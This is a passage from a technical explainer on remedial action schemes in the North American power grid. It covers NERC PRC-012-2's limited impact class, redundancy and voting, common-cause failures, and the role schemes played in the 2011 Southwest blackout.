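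The scheme's margins come from several sources. Fan and colleagues found that its settings were conservative because engineers had carried them over from the previous scheme and tuned them by hand. Tripping whole units usually adds more margin. The scheme also has an explicit allowance for the wind farms, because they are far from the plant and tripping them relieves the western lines less. In simulations of one severe fault, Shah and colleagues found that tripping 627 MW of wind had about the same effect on voltage as tripping 497 MW of coal, a ratio of 1.26, and they set the allowance factor at 1.3. The published comparison covers only this fault, with low coal output and high wind, so the factor may be less accurate in other conditions, although operators can change it.

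Larger margins can cause unnecessary trips, and restarting units afterward costs money. Fan and colleagues cite a 2011 review of the scheme that found this cost significant, and they estimate the benefit of better settings at several hundred thousand dollars a year.

### Missing cases and wrong models

All these calculations depend on a list of events that someone has to write. Hillberg and colleagues point out that event-based schemes give no protection against unforeseen events, and their test grid shows how easily a list can miss one. With exports reduced to 515 MW, the grid survived every single fault on their original list. They then considered a circuit breaker failure that was missing from that list, and that a scheme built from the list would therefore not have covered. The failure would disconnect two lines together and overload a third to 124% of its rating. If the third line tripped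 before operators could act, a fourth would reach 153%, and losing that line would make the grid unstable.

New construction can also make a list incomplete. When PacifiCorp connected a 500 kV line from the wind farms, the same flow west of Jim Bridger could come from many mixtures of coal and wind, but the old logic could trip only coal units. Engineers changed the logic to count the incoming power as if it came from a fifth unit at the plant, then ran 130 test cases for which planners had specified the correct action. The tests showed that the logic needed changing in some situations. The cases cover a tiny share of the possible combinations, but many combinations use the same logic, so they probably tested the program much better than they tested the coefficients.

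A complete list would still depend on the model. Planners traditionally work from a few standard cases, such as a heavily loaded summer day. Fan and colleagues tried to cover a whole year of operation, as part of a project to calculate arming levels by machine learning. They generated 11,670 power flow cases and found matches for 295 of 365 representative operating points. From each match, they built a series of cases with rising flows. Only 116 of the 295 series were ready for dynamic simulation, partly because some equipment models were inaccurate or out of date.

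A plausible but incorrect value, such as a wrong line rating, does not alert the planner to a problem the way a simulation that will not start does. Day-to-day operating studies have the same weakness. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) reports that studies made the day before a planned line outage found no problem, and that wrong model parameters hid the danger in the real-time analysis. By the time operators opened the line, generation was about 150% of the amount in the day-ahead study, according to WECC.

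Planners can catch some model errors by simulating past disturbances and comparing the results with recordings. Fan and colleagues identified past operations of the Jim Bridger scheme, and Peak Reliability, then the western grid's coordinator, simulated them. This check is most useful for conditions that resemble a past event. It gives much less assurance about a severe fault that has never happened, which is often the reason the owner installed the scheme.

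## Classifying schemes by the consequences of failure

Planners can use the same grid model to estimate the harm a scheme does when it malfunctions. They simulate the outage with the scheme failing to act, then simulate the scheme acting when nothing has happened, and check how far the disturbance spreads in each case. PRC-012-2 sorts schemes into two classes by the result. If the grid can withstand either error, the scheme can qualify as limited impact, and its owner may then build it without backup equipment and test it half as often.

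### What limited impact means

If a limited impact RAS fails to operate or operates inadvertently, it cannot "cause or contribute to" cascading, uncontrolled separation (the grid breaking into unplanned islands), angular instability, voltage instability, voltage collapse, or power oscillations that die away too slowly or not at all on the Bulk Electric System (BES).

Henneberg and Erwin explain that the drafters included "contribute" because a scheme may be one of many factors in a disturbance, and removing any one of them might have prevented it. Suppose a scheme fails to relieve an overloaded line, the line trips, and a cascade follows only because a neighbouring line is out for repair. The scheme's owner could argue that the repair caused the cascade, but could not deny that the scheme's failure contributed to it.

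The list does not include an overloaded line, a damaged transformer or a blackout confined to one town. One of NERC's examples of a limited impact RAS is a scheme that protects equipment from high-voltage damage, so the failure of such a scheme can still be expensive for its owner. The definition is based on effects on the BES as a whole because the purpose of PRC-012-2 is to keep schemes from endangering it.

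The NERC committees that studied regional practice in 2013 wanted to judge the consequences of a failure only by the electrical scale of the event, not its geographic extent, because they found it hard to separate "wide" effects from "local" ones. NPCC, the northeastern body, had already run into this difficulty. Its definition of a local area allows for a large territory with few substations or a small one with many.

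### Who decides, and what changes

The owner proposes the class in its Attachment 1 file and justifies it with studies, and the Reliability Coordinator decides. Owners can also request the class for schemes that were running before 2021, but NERC asks them in its notes to show that the grid would meet its performance requirements if a single component of the scheme malfunctioned or failed. Taken literally, this means an older scheme must pass the same tests that the class exempts schemes from.

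A scheme in this class needs a functional test every twelve years instead of every six. When the Planning Coordinator evaluates the scheme every five years, it checks that the scheme still fits the definition of the class instead of applying the single-component tests.

This exemption replaces evidence that a scheme tolerates the failure of any single component with evidence that the grid can survive the failure of the entire scheme. An ordinary scheme is allowed even if its complete failure would black out a region, provided that no single faulty component can cause that. A limited impact scheme may depend on one relay and one communication channel, because the grid must survive without the scheme. However, the limited impact definition does not require lines to stay within their ratings or voltages within their limits, which the single-component tests do require.

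The owner still has to submit the scheme for review, analyse its operations and correct its defects. The class does not exempt the scheme from TPL-001 either. FERC notes that, for certain contingencies, TPL-001 allows planners to disconnect no more than 75 MW of customers beyond those cut off by the fault itself. A scheme that sheds 90 MW for such a contingency would break that rule even if it barely affected the rest of the grid.

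### The regional classes it absorbed

The western and northeastern regions were already sorting their schemes by consequence. The table gives their classes as NERC recorded them in 2013.

| Region | Class | Which schemes belonged to it |
|---|---|---|
| West | Local Area Protection Scheme (LAPS) | Failure to operate would not break WECC's performance criteria, lose 300 MW or more of load, or lose 1,000 MW or more of generation |
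| West | Wide Area Protection Scheme | Failure to operate would do at least one of these |
| West | Safety Net | The scheme deals with extreme events, such as the loss of several elements |
| Northeast | Type I | The scheme responds to contingencies that the region designs for, and its failure or misoperation would have a significant adverse impact outside the local area |
| Northeast | Type II | The scheme responds to extreme contingencies, and its failure or misoperation would have the same kind of impact |
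| Northeast | Type III | Failure or misoperation would have no significant adverse impact outside the local area |

NPCC counted five outcomes as significant adverse impacts: instability, an unacceptable dynamic response or equipment tripping, voltages beyond emergency limits, line loadings beyond emergency limits, and an unacceptable loss of load. A Type I scheme helps the region meet its design criteria, while a Type II scheme protects against events more severe than those criteria cover.

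Texas also had two types of scheme, but it sorted them partly by what they controlled. Any scheme that altered a generator's output was Type 1, the wide-area type, so a scheme that tripped a 20 MW wind farm would have counted as wide-area. Texas dropped this classification in February 2014.

PRC-012-2 accepted every existing LAPS and Type III scheme as limited impact on the day it took effect. Henneberg and Erwin say only that these classes "reasonably approximate" the limited-impact class. The match is weaker for LAPS because its definition covers failure to operate but not inadvertent operation. A scheme that could trip 1,200 MW by mistake might therefore have qualified, as long as the grid could tolerate its failure to operate.

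Evidence of a mismatch also appeared before the standard was final. NERC's *2010-05.3 Phase 3 of Protection Systems* (2016) collects industry comments on a draft, including one from Peak Reliability, then the western coordinator. Peak reported that four existing LAPS could contribute to cascading or voltage collapse if they failed to operate, and it planned to work with WECC to update their classes before the standard took effect.

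The final standard does not extend the automatic acceptance to later schemes. Instead, the Reliability Coordinator decides whether each new scheme is limited impact. Hydro One, an Ontario utility, had asked NERC to accept future Type III schemes too, warning that a new scheme could be Type III under NPCC's rules without being limited impact under NERC's.

### The definition applied to examples

NERC's main example is a scheme that trips generation to relieve an overloaded line, such as the scheme at the plant with four 200 MW units and two 500 MW lines. If this scheme acts by mistake while the plant is at full output, it trips two units and the grid loses 400 MW. The owner has to show that frequency and voltage would remain acceptable. That is probably easy to show on a large interconnection, which already has to plan for losing any single generating unit.

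Failure to operate is harder to classify. With one line gone, the other carries 800 MW, 60% above its rating. NERC accepts an overload if it does no harm outside a "contained" area that the owner's studies defined beforehand. Suppose the overloaded line sags and trips, cutting off the plant. The scheme can be limited impact if the city's other lines can bring in the missing 800 MW, but not if they overload and trip in turn, causing a cascade. WECC's old limit of 1,000 MW of lost generation would not have distinguished between these two outcomes.

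Another example is a centrally controlled scheme that sheds load when voltage falls, to protect a contained area from voltage collapse. If it fails, the area's voltage may collapse, which is one of the forbidden outcomes. The scheme therefore fits the definition only if the definition allows a collapse that stays inside the area. A reviewer who read the definition without NERC's notes could reasonably reject this scheme.

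NERC also describes a scheme that trips a generating unit before it falls out of step with the grid. If the scheme fails, the unit slips out of step, which is a form of angular instability. The scheme's class depends on how the neighbouring relays respond. Many line relays detect a short circuit from the ratio of voltage to current, and a slipping generator makes this ratio swing widely. The swing may resemble a fault and cause a relay to open a healthy line. The scheme can be limited impact if the swings trip only the unit and the equipment directly connected to it.

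The Jim Bridger scheme addresses a similar problem on a much larger scale. If it failed and all four 530 MW units had to disconnect, the grid would lose 2,120 MW, more than twice WECC's limit for a LAPS.

### How load growth can move a scheme out of the class

A scheme can lose its limited-impact classification even if its wiring and settings stay the same. Suppose two lines supply a valley with a peak load of 200 MW, and a central controller sheds 60 MW if the voltage falls after one line is lost. Studies show that if the controller fails, the valley blacks out but voltages outside it remain normal, so the coordinator accepts the scheme as limited impact.

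If the load grows by 4% a year, it reaches 243 MW after five years and 296 MW after ten. The remaining line consumes more reactive power as it carries more load, and at some level a collapse in the valley will also lower the voltage at substations outside it. The scheme then no longer fits the definition. WECC's old rule would have excluded it once the potential loss reached 300 MW, in the eleventh year. The present definition has no such threshold, so someone has to repeat the study to check whether the scheme still qualifies. A new 150 MW data centre could cause the same change all at once.

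Inadvertent operation can also become more serious. The controller disconnects particular feeders, so as their load grows, a false trip removes more than the 60 MW considered in the original study.

For this reason, NERC requires the five-yearly evaluation to check the scheme's class, and allows an earlier evaluation after a major change to the grid. But if the data centre opens soon after an evaluation, the scheme could keep its old class for almost five years, because TPL-001 assessments assume that the scheme works.

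Once the Planning Coordinator finds that the valley's scheme no longer qualifies, the scheme has to meet the single-component tests. If it has only one controller, the owner may have to add a second, which is a functional modification and needs a new review. Operators may have to restrict power flows until the work is finished. The testing interval drops from twelve years to six, so a scheme last tested eight years earlier would be overdue. PRC-012-2 includes no grace period.

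### The case for grading scrutiny by consequence

The argument for two classes is that engineering time and money should go where failure would do the most damage. Suppose two schemes each fail once in every hundred times they are needed. Failure of the first blacks out 100 MW of customers, and failure of the second blacks out 5,000 MW. An independent backup would prevent almost all of these failures, saving about 1 MW of expected loss each time the first scheme is needed and about 50 MW each time the second is needed, although the two backups may cost much the same. NERC concluded that making limited impact schemes pass the single-component tests would complicate their design with little benefit to the BES.

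A group of electric cooperatives led by ACES took this reasoning further and argued that PRC-012-2 should not apply to limited impact schemes at all. The 2013 committees had already considered and rejected a lower threshold. If an owner relies on a scheme to meet a NERC standard, the scheme's failure violates that standard, however small the effect. An exempt scheme would also not be evaluated periodically, so nobody would be required to check whether the valley's load had grown too large for the scheme to still count as limited impact.

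### Objections to the two classes

Texas RE, the regional body in Texas, called the criteria vague and wanted all schemes treated equally. ITC, a transmission company, supported the class but feared that owners would overuse it. ACES asked how an owner could prove that a scheme does not contribute to cascading. An owner can't strictly prove this, because a study can show only that no cascade occurred in the cases it simulated. Florida Power & Light suggested limiting the definition to the conditions in the latest TPL-001 stability assessment. That would have described the evidence more accurately, but it would also have let a scheme qualify because the assessment had left out a dangerous case. NERC did not adopt the suggestion.

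Numerical limits would make decisions more uniform. In 2013, NERC's committees proposed treating a scheme's impact as significant if its failure or inadvertent operation could cause any of the following:

- the loss of 300 MW or more of load, not counting customers whom the fault itself cuts off
- the loss of more generation than the largest single source in the interconnection
- a loss of synchronism between parts of the grid that each contain more than one power plant
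- oscillations that grow.

These were warning signs that planners could check without working out how far a cascade would spread. The final standard replaced them with a judgement about the cascade. PSEG, a New Jersey utility, objected to the change and asked for one continent-wide set of criteria. Fixed limits have a drawback, since a scheme that could lose 290 MW of load in a weak part of the grid may be more dangerous than one that could lose 310 MW in a strong part. But without them, two coordinators can classify identical schemes differently, which is the kind of inconsistency PRC-012-2 was meant to end.

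Bonneville proposed instead to define a limited impact scheme as one that could affect only a local area, and not the BES of any neighbouring company. This would have protected neighbours from lesser harms that the present definition permits, such as an overload, but it would also have let owners define their own local areas. FERC declined to require a formal glossary definition because schemes vary so much and only PRC-012-2 uses the term.

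The two classes in PRC-012-2 are also coarse. The committees had proposed four, separating schemes for planned contingencies from schemes for extreme events, much as NPCC did. Under the standard, a scheme that protects one large plant has the same six-year testing interval as one that protects half an interconnection. The single-component tests vary more, because their limits depend partly on the event the scheme addresses.

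A more serious weakness is that schemes are usually classified using the same models used to design them. A model that overstates the grid's strength can hide the danger of failure as well as produce the wrong arming level, and the owner then leaves out backup that the scheme needs. A coordinator could guard against this by asking for the failure study to be repeated with higher loads and lower line ratings. If a modest change turns a local blackout into a cascade, the scheme is a poor candidate for the class that doesn't require backup.

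Several limited impact schemes may also act together. Suppose five schemes each trip 300 MW of wind generation when voltage falls, and the grid can easily absorb the loss of any one group. A severe fault that lowers the voltage at all five sites could remove 1,500 MW at once. The word "contribute" seems broad enough to exclude such schemes from the class, but testing them one at a time will not reveal the problem. The Planning Coordinator must check every scheme, including limited impact ones, for harmful interactions with others, but PRC-012-2 does not require simulating the whole group acting or failing together. The Reliability Coordinator's database could help planners choose which schemes to simulate together, but it would not help with a scheme that nobody had classified as a RAS, as happened at the San Onofre nuclear plant before the 2011 blackout in the Southwest.

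## Failure to operate and inadvertent operation

Under PRC-012-2, a scheme outside the limited impact class must pass two tests for problems in a single component. R4.1.5 covers a failure that prevents the scheme from operating when needed, and R4.1.4 covers a malfunction that causes it to operate inadvertently.

### What the grid must withstand

Under R4.1.5, the grid must still meet the TPL-001 requirements for the contingency the scheme was built for, even if one component of the scheme fails when it should operate. NERC gives the example of a plant that becomes unstable after a short circuit unless a scheme trips one of its units. If the scheme depends on a single relay and that relay fails, the plant becomes unstable and the scheme does not meet the requirement.

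Under R4.1.4, if the malfunction of one component makes the scheme operate inadvertently, the grid must meet all of these conditions:

- It stays stable.
- Cascading does not occur.
- No line or other equipment exceeds its rating.
- Voltages settle within the planners' limits, including limits on how far they may shift.
- Voltage swings in the first moments also stay within the planners' limits.

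The original standard, PRC-012-0, applied to any inadvertent operation. The present test covers only those that a single malfunction can cause, so an owner can pass it either by showing that the grid tolerates such an operation or by designing the scheme so that no single malfunction can cause one. According to NERC, the worst case is often that the scheme takes all its programmed actions at once.

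The conditions do not cover customers losing power. NERC reasons that a scheme may shed load only where TPL-001 allows it for a given contingency, so a false operation cannot shed more than the rules already permit. However, a false operation can still disconnect customers when nothing has happened on the grid. The conditions do not cover frequency explicitly either, although a severe drop would presumably count as instability. WECC's limit on how much generation a scheme may drop addresses frequency more directly.

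TPL-001 sets no performance requirements for extreme events, so R4.1.5 places no requirement on schemes designed for them, and such a scheme may depend on a single relay. R4.1.4 still applies in full. This is reasonable, because a scheme that fails during an extreme event leaves the grid no worse off than it would be without the scheme, whereas a false trip on an ordinary day harms a healthy grid. Henneberg and Erwin expect the rule to encourage owners of these schemes to use voting, which guards against false trips, rather than simple duplication.

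### Which components count

NERC lists the components an owner would typically duplicate and adds automatic arming to the parts that must withstand a failure. The table gives an example of each for the two-line scheme at an export of 1,400 MW, when losing a line requires tripping two 200 MW units.

| Component | A fault that stops the scheme | A fault that makes it act wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor | It reads 900 MW, so the scheme does not arm | It reads 1,900 MW, so losing a line trips five units |
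| Relay that detects outages | A stuck contact hides an open line | A loose wire makes a healthy line look open |
| Communication channel | The trip command never reaches the plant | The receiver mistakes noise for a trip command |
| Direct-current supply | A blown fuse shuts down the controller | A loss of supply releases a relay, which signals an open line |
| Logic processor | The controller freezes | The controller closes its trip contacts by mistake |
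| Trip circuit | A broken trip coil leaves a unit connected | A wiring fault energises the coil |
| Automatic arming | The scheme stays unarmed above 1,000 MW | The scheme arms too early, so losing a line may trip a unit needlessly |

Arming is easy to overlook because it happens before the disturbance. A scheme will fail to operate if its only arming circuit has failed, even if every other component is duplicated.

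NERC's list goes only as far as the trip coil, the electromagnet that releases a circuit breaker, and does not mention the breaker's mechanism. WECC considers a stuck breaker a credible failure even if the breaker has two coils. Two older NERC standards included this explicitly for the West, but NERC retired them, and no other standard had adopted the wording when WECC published its guide in 2022. In the Northeast, NPCC requires protection against a stuck breaker wherever a Type I scheme depends on that breaker.

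Some parts need not be duplicated. According to WECC, two sets of equipment can share a battery if each has its own fused circuit and an alarm reports battery failures. They can also share a voltage transformer if each uses a separate winding, and their radio channels can share a tower and antenna. Losing the tower would disable both channels, but WECC classes the loss of a well-maintained tower as "non-credible", which is a judgement about how often towers fail.

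### Duplication, over-arming and backup actions

The most common remedy is to build two complete sets of equipment, usually called A and B, either of which can trip the generators. WECC advises separating them all the way from the sensors to the trip circuits. Staff can then take one set out of service for repair while the other protects the grid, but a single failure during the repair could disable the scheme. Some utilities keep operating normally during repairs. Others accept the risk only until they can switch in a third, standby set, or they reduce the flows they allow. WECC permits either approach, so a scheme that passes R4.1.5 may spend part of each year in a condition that would not pass.

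Over-arming means preparing to trip more than the contingency requires. When the plant is producing 1,400 MW, the owner of the two-line scheme could arm three units instead of two. If one unit fails to trip, the other two still remove the required 400 MW, and the remaining line carries 1,000 MW, which is its limit. If all three trip, the plant loses 600 MW and the line carries 800 MW. The owner therefore has to show that losing 600 MW is acceptable, both after a real outage and after a false trip with both lines in service.

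That second condition can restrict exports. Suppose, as before, that losing more than 800 MW at once would trigger load shedding elsewhere. At 1,600 MW of export, the scheme must trip three units and arms four, a total of 800 MW, which is acceptable. At 1,800 MW, it must trip four and would have to arm five, a total of 1,000 MW. The owner would then have to limit exports to 1,600 MW or find another remedy, such as duplicate trip circuits, for the last 200 MW.

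Over-arming protects against the failure of one unit's trip circuit or breaker, but not against the failure of a controller that all the units share. It also makes nearly every correct operation larger than necessary. NERC warns that changes on the grid can use up the margin, so a scheme sheds too little load if one block fails to disconnect.

A backup action deals with the failure after it happens. For example, if the breaker on the low-voltage side of a generator's transformer fails to open, the scheme can open the one on the high-voltage side. Ordinary breaker failure protection similarly opens the neighbouring breakers, but WECC warns that this may disconnect healthy equipment and so act like a second contingency. It may also take too long. In the most severe case, the Jim Bridger scheme has about 22 milliseconds to spare, so a backup breaker that needed 25 milliseconds to open would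 miss the deadline even if it received its command at the moment the first breaker should have opened.

For slow problems, operators can serve as the backup. NERC accepts manual action if operators can complete it within the time that the equipment's ratings allow. If each line in the example could carry 1,400 MW for 15 minutes, a tested procedure for cutting the plant's output to 1,000 MW within ten minutes would be enough. When an alarm indicates that part of the scheme has failed, operators can also reduce exports before any line is lost, so that the scheme no longer needs to be armed.

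### The arithmetic of voting

Voting among three channels, each a complete path from a sensor to a trip command, can reduce both kinds of failure. Let *p* be the probability that a channel fails to send a trip command when one is needed, and *q* the probability that it sends one during a disturbance that should not trigger the scheme. The table compares voting with simpler arrangements, assuming for illustration that *p* is 2% and *q* is 0.5%.

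| Channels that must agree | Failure to operate | Inadvertent operation |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | *p* = 2% | *q* = 0.5% |
| One out of two | *p*² = 0.04% | 2*q* − *q*² = 1.0% |
| Two out of two | 2*p* − *p*² = 3.96% | *q*² = 0.0025% |
| Two out of three | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.12% | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ = 0.0075% |

A two-out-of-three scheme fails when at least two of its channels fail. Each of the three possible pairs has probability *p*²(1 − *p*) of failing while the remaining channel works, and all three channels fail with probability *p*³, so the total probability of failure is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With these values, two-out-of-three voting fails to operate about one-seventeenth as often as a single channel and trips falsely about one-sixty-seventh as often. One-out-of-two is the most dependable arrangement in the table, but it trips falsely about twice as often as a single channel.

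For large schemes, WECC describes a design in which sets A and B each contain three controllers that vote two out of three, and either set can trip. The Jim Bridger scheme uses this design. Miller and colleagues explain that each set votes on its inputs, internal calculations and outputs, and that the sets have separate batteries. To save money, PacifiCorp duplicated rather than tripled the communication channels from distant sites and the units that measure fault severity, and connected one of each pair to each set.

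With the same *p* and *q*, and all channels independent, both sets would fail together about 1.4 times in a million. The probability of inadvertent operation would be 0.015%, still far below that of a single channel. Miller and colleagues make a similar point by counting the hardware failures needed to stop the scheme from operating. It takes four at once in particular places, two in each set.

The second set also introduced a risk of tripping more units than necessary. The sets use different power meters, so when a reading is close to a threshold, one set may select unit 1 and the other unit 2, and both would trip. In tests, the sets' choices differed quite often, mostly because of small differences between the meters. PacifiCorp and its supplier added two supervisory processors that compare the sets' planned actions in advance. If the plans differ, the processors allow only the set with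 the healthier equipment to act, or a preset one if both are equally healthy. This check takes about 12 milliseconds, so after a first event that trips generation, the controllers hold any further event until 16 milliseconds have passed.

### When failures are not independent

All the formulas in the table assume that channels fail independently of one another. Lundteigen and Rausand make the same assumption in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, a set of slides on the general standard for electronic safety systems, where they derive their two-out-of-three formula for "identical and independent channels". In practice, a single cause, such as a flood or a programming error, can make several channels fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

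A simple way to include it is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each channel's failures strikes every channel at once. exida, a safety consultancy, splits the failure rate in this way and adds the two parts. Applied to the example, the probability that a one-out-of-two scheme fails becomes approximately:

((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

If β is 10%, again only an illustration, the probability rises from 0.04% to 0.23%. For two-out-of-three voting it rises from 0.12% to 0.30%. For the design with two sets of three controllers it rises from 1.4 in a million to 0.2%, about 1,400 times as high. Expanding from two channels to six therefore reduces the probability of failure to operate only slightly, because the shared part, β*p*, stays at 0.2% regardless of the number of channels.

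Two-out-of-two is an exception. Its probability of failure falls slightly, from 3.96% to 3.77%, which exida calls counterintuitive. A failure in either channel can disable such a scheme, so it fails on fewer occasions when both channels fail together than when they fail separately.

Redundant systems can fail together when they run the same software. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) describes two fully redundant control centres that failed four minutes apart. Their software adjusted power plants' output and was not a RAS, but the redundancy was of the same kind. On 10 December 2019, staff updated the second centre, switched control to it and then updated the first. The update had lengthened an alarm message from 79 characters to 81, but the program had room for only 80. About an hour and a quarter after the switch, a measured value jumped by 267 MW,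 which set off the alarm and crashed a critical task. Staff returned control to the first centre, where the same alarm crashed the same task. The dispatcher had to tell the plants to hold their output steady.

The Jim Bridger controllers are exposed to the same risk because both sets run the same logic. An error in that logic would lead all six controllers to the same wrong decision, and that decision would pass every vote. The supervisors use different hardware and software, but they check for disagreement between the sets and would find none. The count of four failures includes only hardware failures.

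Duplicate hardware cannot compensate for a bad setting. Engineers keep the Jim Bridger coefficients in one database and transfer them from it to the controllers, so a planner's wrong value would reach every channel. A deliberate change by an operator can also keep a scheme from operating. Before switching out a line in Wyoming on 13 November 2025, PacifiCorp raised the arming setpoint of its Aeolus scheme to prevent an inadvertent operation. According to WECC, the scheme would not operate at the new setpoint.

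WECC's guide accepts two microwave systems at one site, on different frequencies, as one way to provide redundant channels. This protects against a failed radio or interference on one frequency, but a fire at the site could cut off both. A fault in the link between two systems can also disable both. In NERC's *Redundant Network Interface Cards on EMS Systems* (2014), a faulty network card broke the connection between a primary control-room system and its backup. Each tried to become the active system, and the conflict took both offline. Systems can also share a clock. Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* cites a 2025 case in which staff replaced a failed satellite clock, and a wrong time setting then led to a loss of monitoring and control.

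The arithmetic is also valid only if whatever creates the need for a scheme does not impair the scheme. NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018) describes a 2017 event in which one relay in the wrong position both led to the loss of a 500 kV line and stopped a scheme from detecting that loss.

### Whether to look beyond single failures

Testing only single failures keeps the work manageable. A scheme with 30 components has 30 possible single failures but 435 pairs, and each pair may need a new simulation. If failures are independent and staff repair faults promptly, almost all pairs are too unlikely to justify the effort. Extra equipment also has its own faults and needs maintenance, as with the supervisors and timers at Jim Bridger.

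A fault can be repaired promptly only if somebody notices it. In *Application Considerations in System Integrity Protection Schemes (SIPS)*, Madani, Novosel and colleagues name hidden failures as significant contributors to blackouts. Suppose a channel has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that only a test would reveal, and its owner tests it every six years. By exida's formulas, the channel is out of action 3% of the time on average. Two independent channels are both out of action 0.12% of the time, but this rises to 0.40% if a tenth of the faults affect both channels. An apparently single failure during a disturbance may therefore be the second, after one that nobody noticed. Self-checking equipment reduces this risk. At Jim Bridger, every device has an alarm contact that reports a loss of power or an internal failure.

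A single programming error can disable several controllers, but the wording of R4.1.5 does not clearly cover this kind of common-cause failure. Two controllers with identical software are two components, unlike a shared fuse, so they can pass the test even though one line of code could stop both. The Reliability Coordinator may still ask about shared software.

The nuclear industry has studied this problem in more depth. Researchers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined how much diversity a safety system needs if common-cause failures are a concern. Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, and they grouped the options by whether the channels use different technologies, different approaches within one technology or different architectures.

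Miller and colleagues report that PacifiCorp's previous Jim Bridger scheme paired a programmable controller with a panel of hard-wired relays, so a software error could not have disabled both. Both were obsolete and difficult to expand, and the company replaced them with two identical sets. A relay panel could hardly have run the new scheme's arming calculations, but the change probably reduced PacifiCorp's protection against design errors. Two different designs, however, would have disagreed more often, leaving the supervisors to decide more cases.

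WECC recommends diversity when a scheme runs on a control room's energy management system. The owner may need a second scheme that does not use that system, because the first could fail if its data stopped updating, as happened in the 2003 Northeast blackout.

Requiring a second design for every scheme would cost too much, but some precautions against common-cause failures are cheap. An owner can list what its duplicate channels share, including software versions, settings files, clocks and cable routes. It can have a second engineer check new settings against the studies. It can also run an update on one set for a while before installing it on the other, which NERC recommended after the 2019 failure. Jim Bridger's two sets would allow this, although they might disagree more often in the meantime. A second design is easiest to justify where studies show that a scheme's complete failure would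 cause a cascade.

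## Interactions with other schemes and protection

A scheme with no faulty parts can still harm the grid, because other automatic equipment reacts to its actions. In an adverse interaction, two schemes, or a scheme and a relay, each act as designed but together worsen conditions on the grid. Several such interactions contributed to the blackout of 8 September 2011, which cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico.

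### How correct actions combine badly

Two schemes can conflict when relieving one line loads another. Suppose a city imports power from the east and the north. One scheme trips eastern generators when the eastern line is overloaded, and another opens the northern line if its current gets too high. When the eastern generators trip, the city still needs the same power, so it draws more from the north. The extra current may then cause the second scheme to open the northern line.

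Schemes can also depend on the same equipment. If two schemes each trip the same 200 MW unit, each can pass its own study, but a storm that triggers both will remove only 200 MW of generation when the grid needs to lose 400 MW. WECC warns that schemes under central control typically share monitors and trip devices, so engineers have to check how one failed device would affect all of them.

Actions can also happen in the wrong order. A scheme meant to act only if automatic reclosing fails must wait long enough for reclosing to finish. If reclosing takes 0.5 seconds and the wait is only 0.3 seconds, the scheme may trip a power plant even though the line was about to return to service.

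A scheme that reconfigures the grid can also change the fault current (the current that flows during a short circuit) available to nearby relays, as NERC notes. Many line relays operate only if the current exceeds a minimum. Suppose that minimum is 1,500 A, and a fault normally draws 3,000 A through the relay. If a scheme has opened one of the lines feeding the area, the same fault may draw only 1,200 A. The relay then doesn't operate, and a more distant relay has to clear the fault later, disconnecting more equipment.

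Heavy flow at low voltage reduces the ratio of voltage to current that many line relays measure, so a relay may open a healthy line as if it had a fault. WECC tells designers to check for this wherever a scheme's operation may leave lines heavily loaded at low voltage.

### The blackout of 8 September 2011

Before the disturbance, power reached the San Diego area by three parallel routes. One was a 500 kV line from Arizona. Another, Path 44, consisted of five 230 kV lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third ran through the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility east of San Diego.

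According to the joint inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012), an Arizona technician skipped a step while isolating a capacitor bank, which caused an arc and then a short circuit. Relays correctly disconnected the Hassayampa–North Gila section of the 500 kV line in 43 milliseconds. Its power shifted to the other two routes, and equipment on IID's network began to trip. Each loss pushed more current onto Path 44. A scheme at San Onofre would open all five of the path's lines if their total current stayed above 8,000 A, or about 3,100 MW.

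| Pacific time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500 kV line trips while carrying 1,391 MW | 5,900 A |
| 15:27:49 | A 156 MW generating unit trips in Mexico | 6,200 A |
| 15:28:16 | IID's two Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 A |
| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer trips, and 444 MW of load follows | Up to 7,800 A, then about 7,200 A |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a 52 MW plant trip around Yuma | 7,800 A |
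| 15:37:55 | A 161 kV line into IID's southern area trips | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 A |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme opens the S Line | 8,700 A |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme opens Path 44 | None |

San Diego, Baja California and Yuma were now cut off from the rest of the western grid with far too little generation. Frequency fell, and relays began disconnecting customers to restore the balance. In Baja California they shed 512 MW of load, but about 590 MW of generation tripped there at nearly the same time, so the area imported more from San Diego than before. Frequency briefly levelled off at about 57.2 Hz, just below the 57.3 Hz at which protection disconnected three San Diego generators. All three areas had lost power by 15:38:38, and San Diego alone had lost 4,293 MW of load.

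### The S Line scheme

The S Line is a 230 kV line from the Imperial Valley substation, which IID shares with San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), to IID's network at El Centro. When more than 269 MW flowed into IID's network, the line's scheme tripped generators in Mexico that fed Imperial Valley. If the flow then exceeded 289 MW, the scheme opened the line.

Tripping the Mexican generators raised the current on Path 44 by 1,100 A, because they were also helping to supply San Diego and the city had to draw more power from the north. Opening the S Line lowered the current by 800 A, because it stopped IID from drawing power through San Diego.

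FERC and NERC simulated what would have happened if the S Line scheme had acted differently. If it had opened the line without tripping the generators, Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 A. IID's network would still have collapsed, but San Diego would probably have kept its power. A small modelling error could change that result, because 7,730 A is only about 3% below the San Onofre trigger. If the scheme had not acted at all, Path 44 would have stayed above 8,000 A and San Diego would still have lost power.

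The scheme operated at its prescribed settings, but those settings did not suit its purpose. IID used the scheme to protect a transformer at El Centro, yet the transformer was carrying only 38% of its normal rating when the scheme acted. The transformer's own overload protection would not have tripped it below 178%. IID had supplied the settings without studying how they coordinated with IID's own protection. SDG&E had checked them against its own relays, but the inquiry found no sign that anyone had checked them against the transformer's protection.

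The scheme may also have been obsolete, because IID had added a second transformer at El Centro and changes at another substation had addressed the other reason for building the scheme.

### The San Onofre scheme

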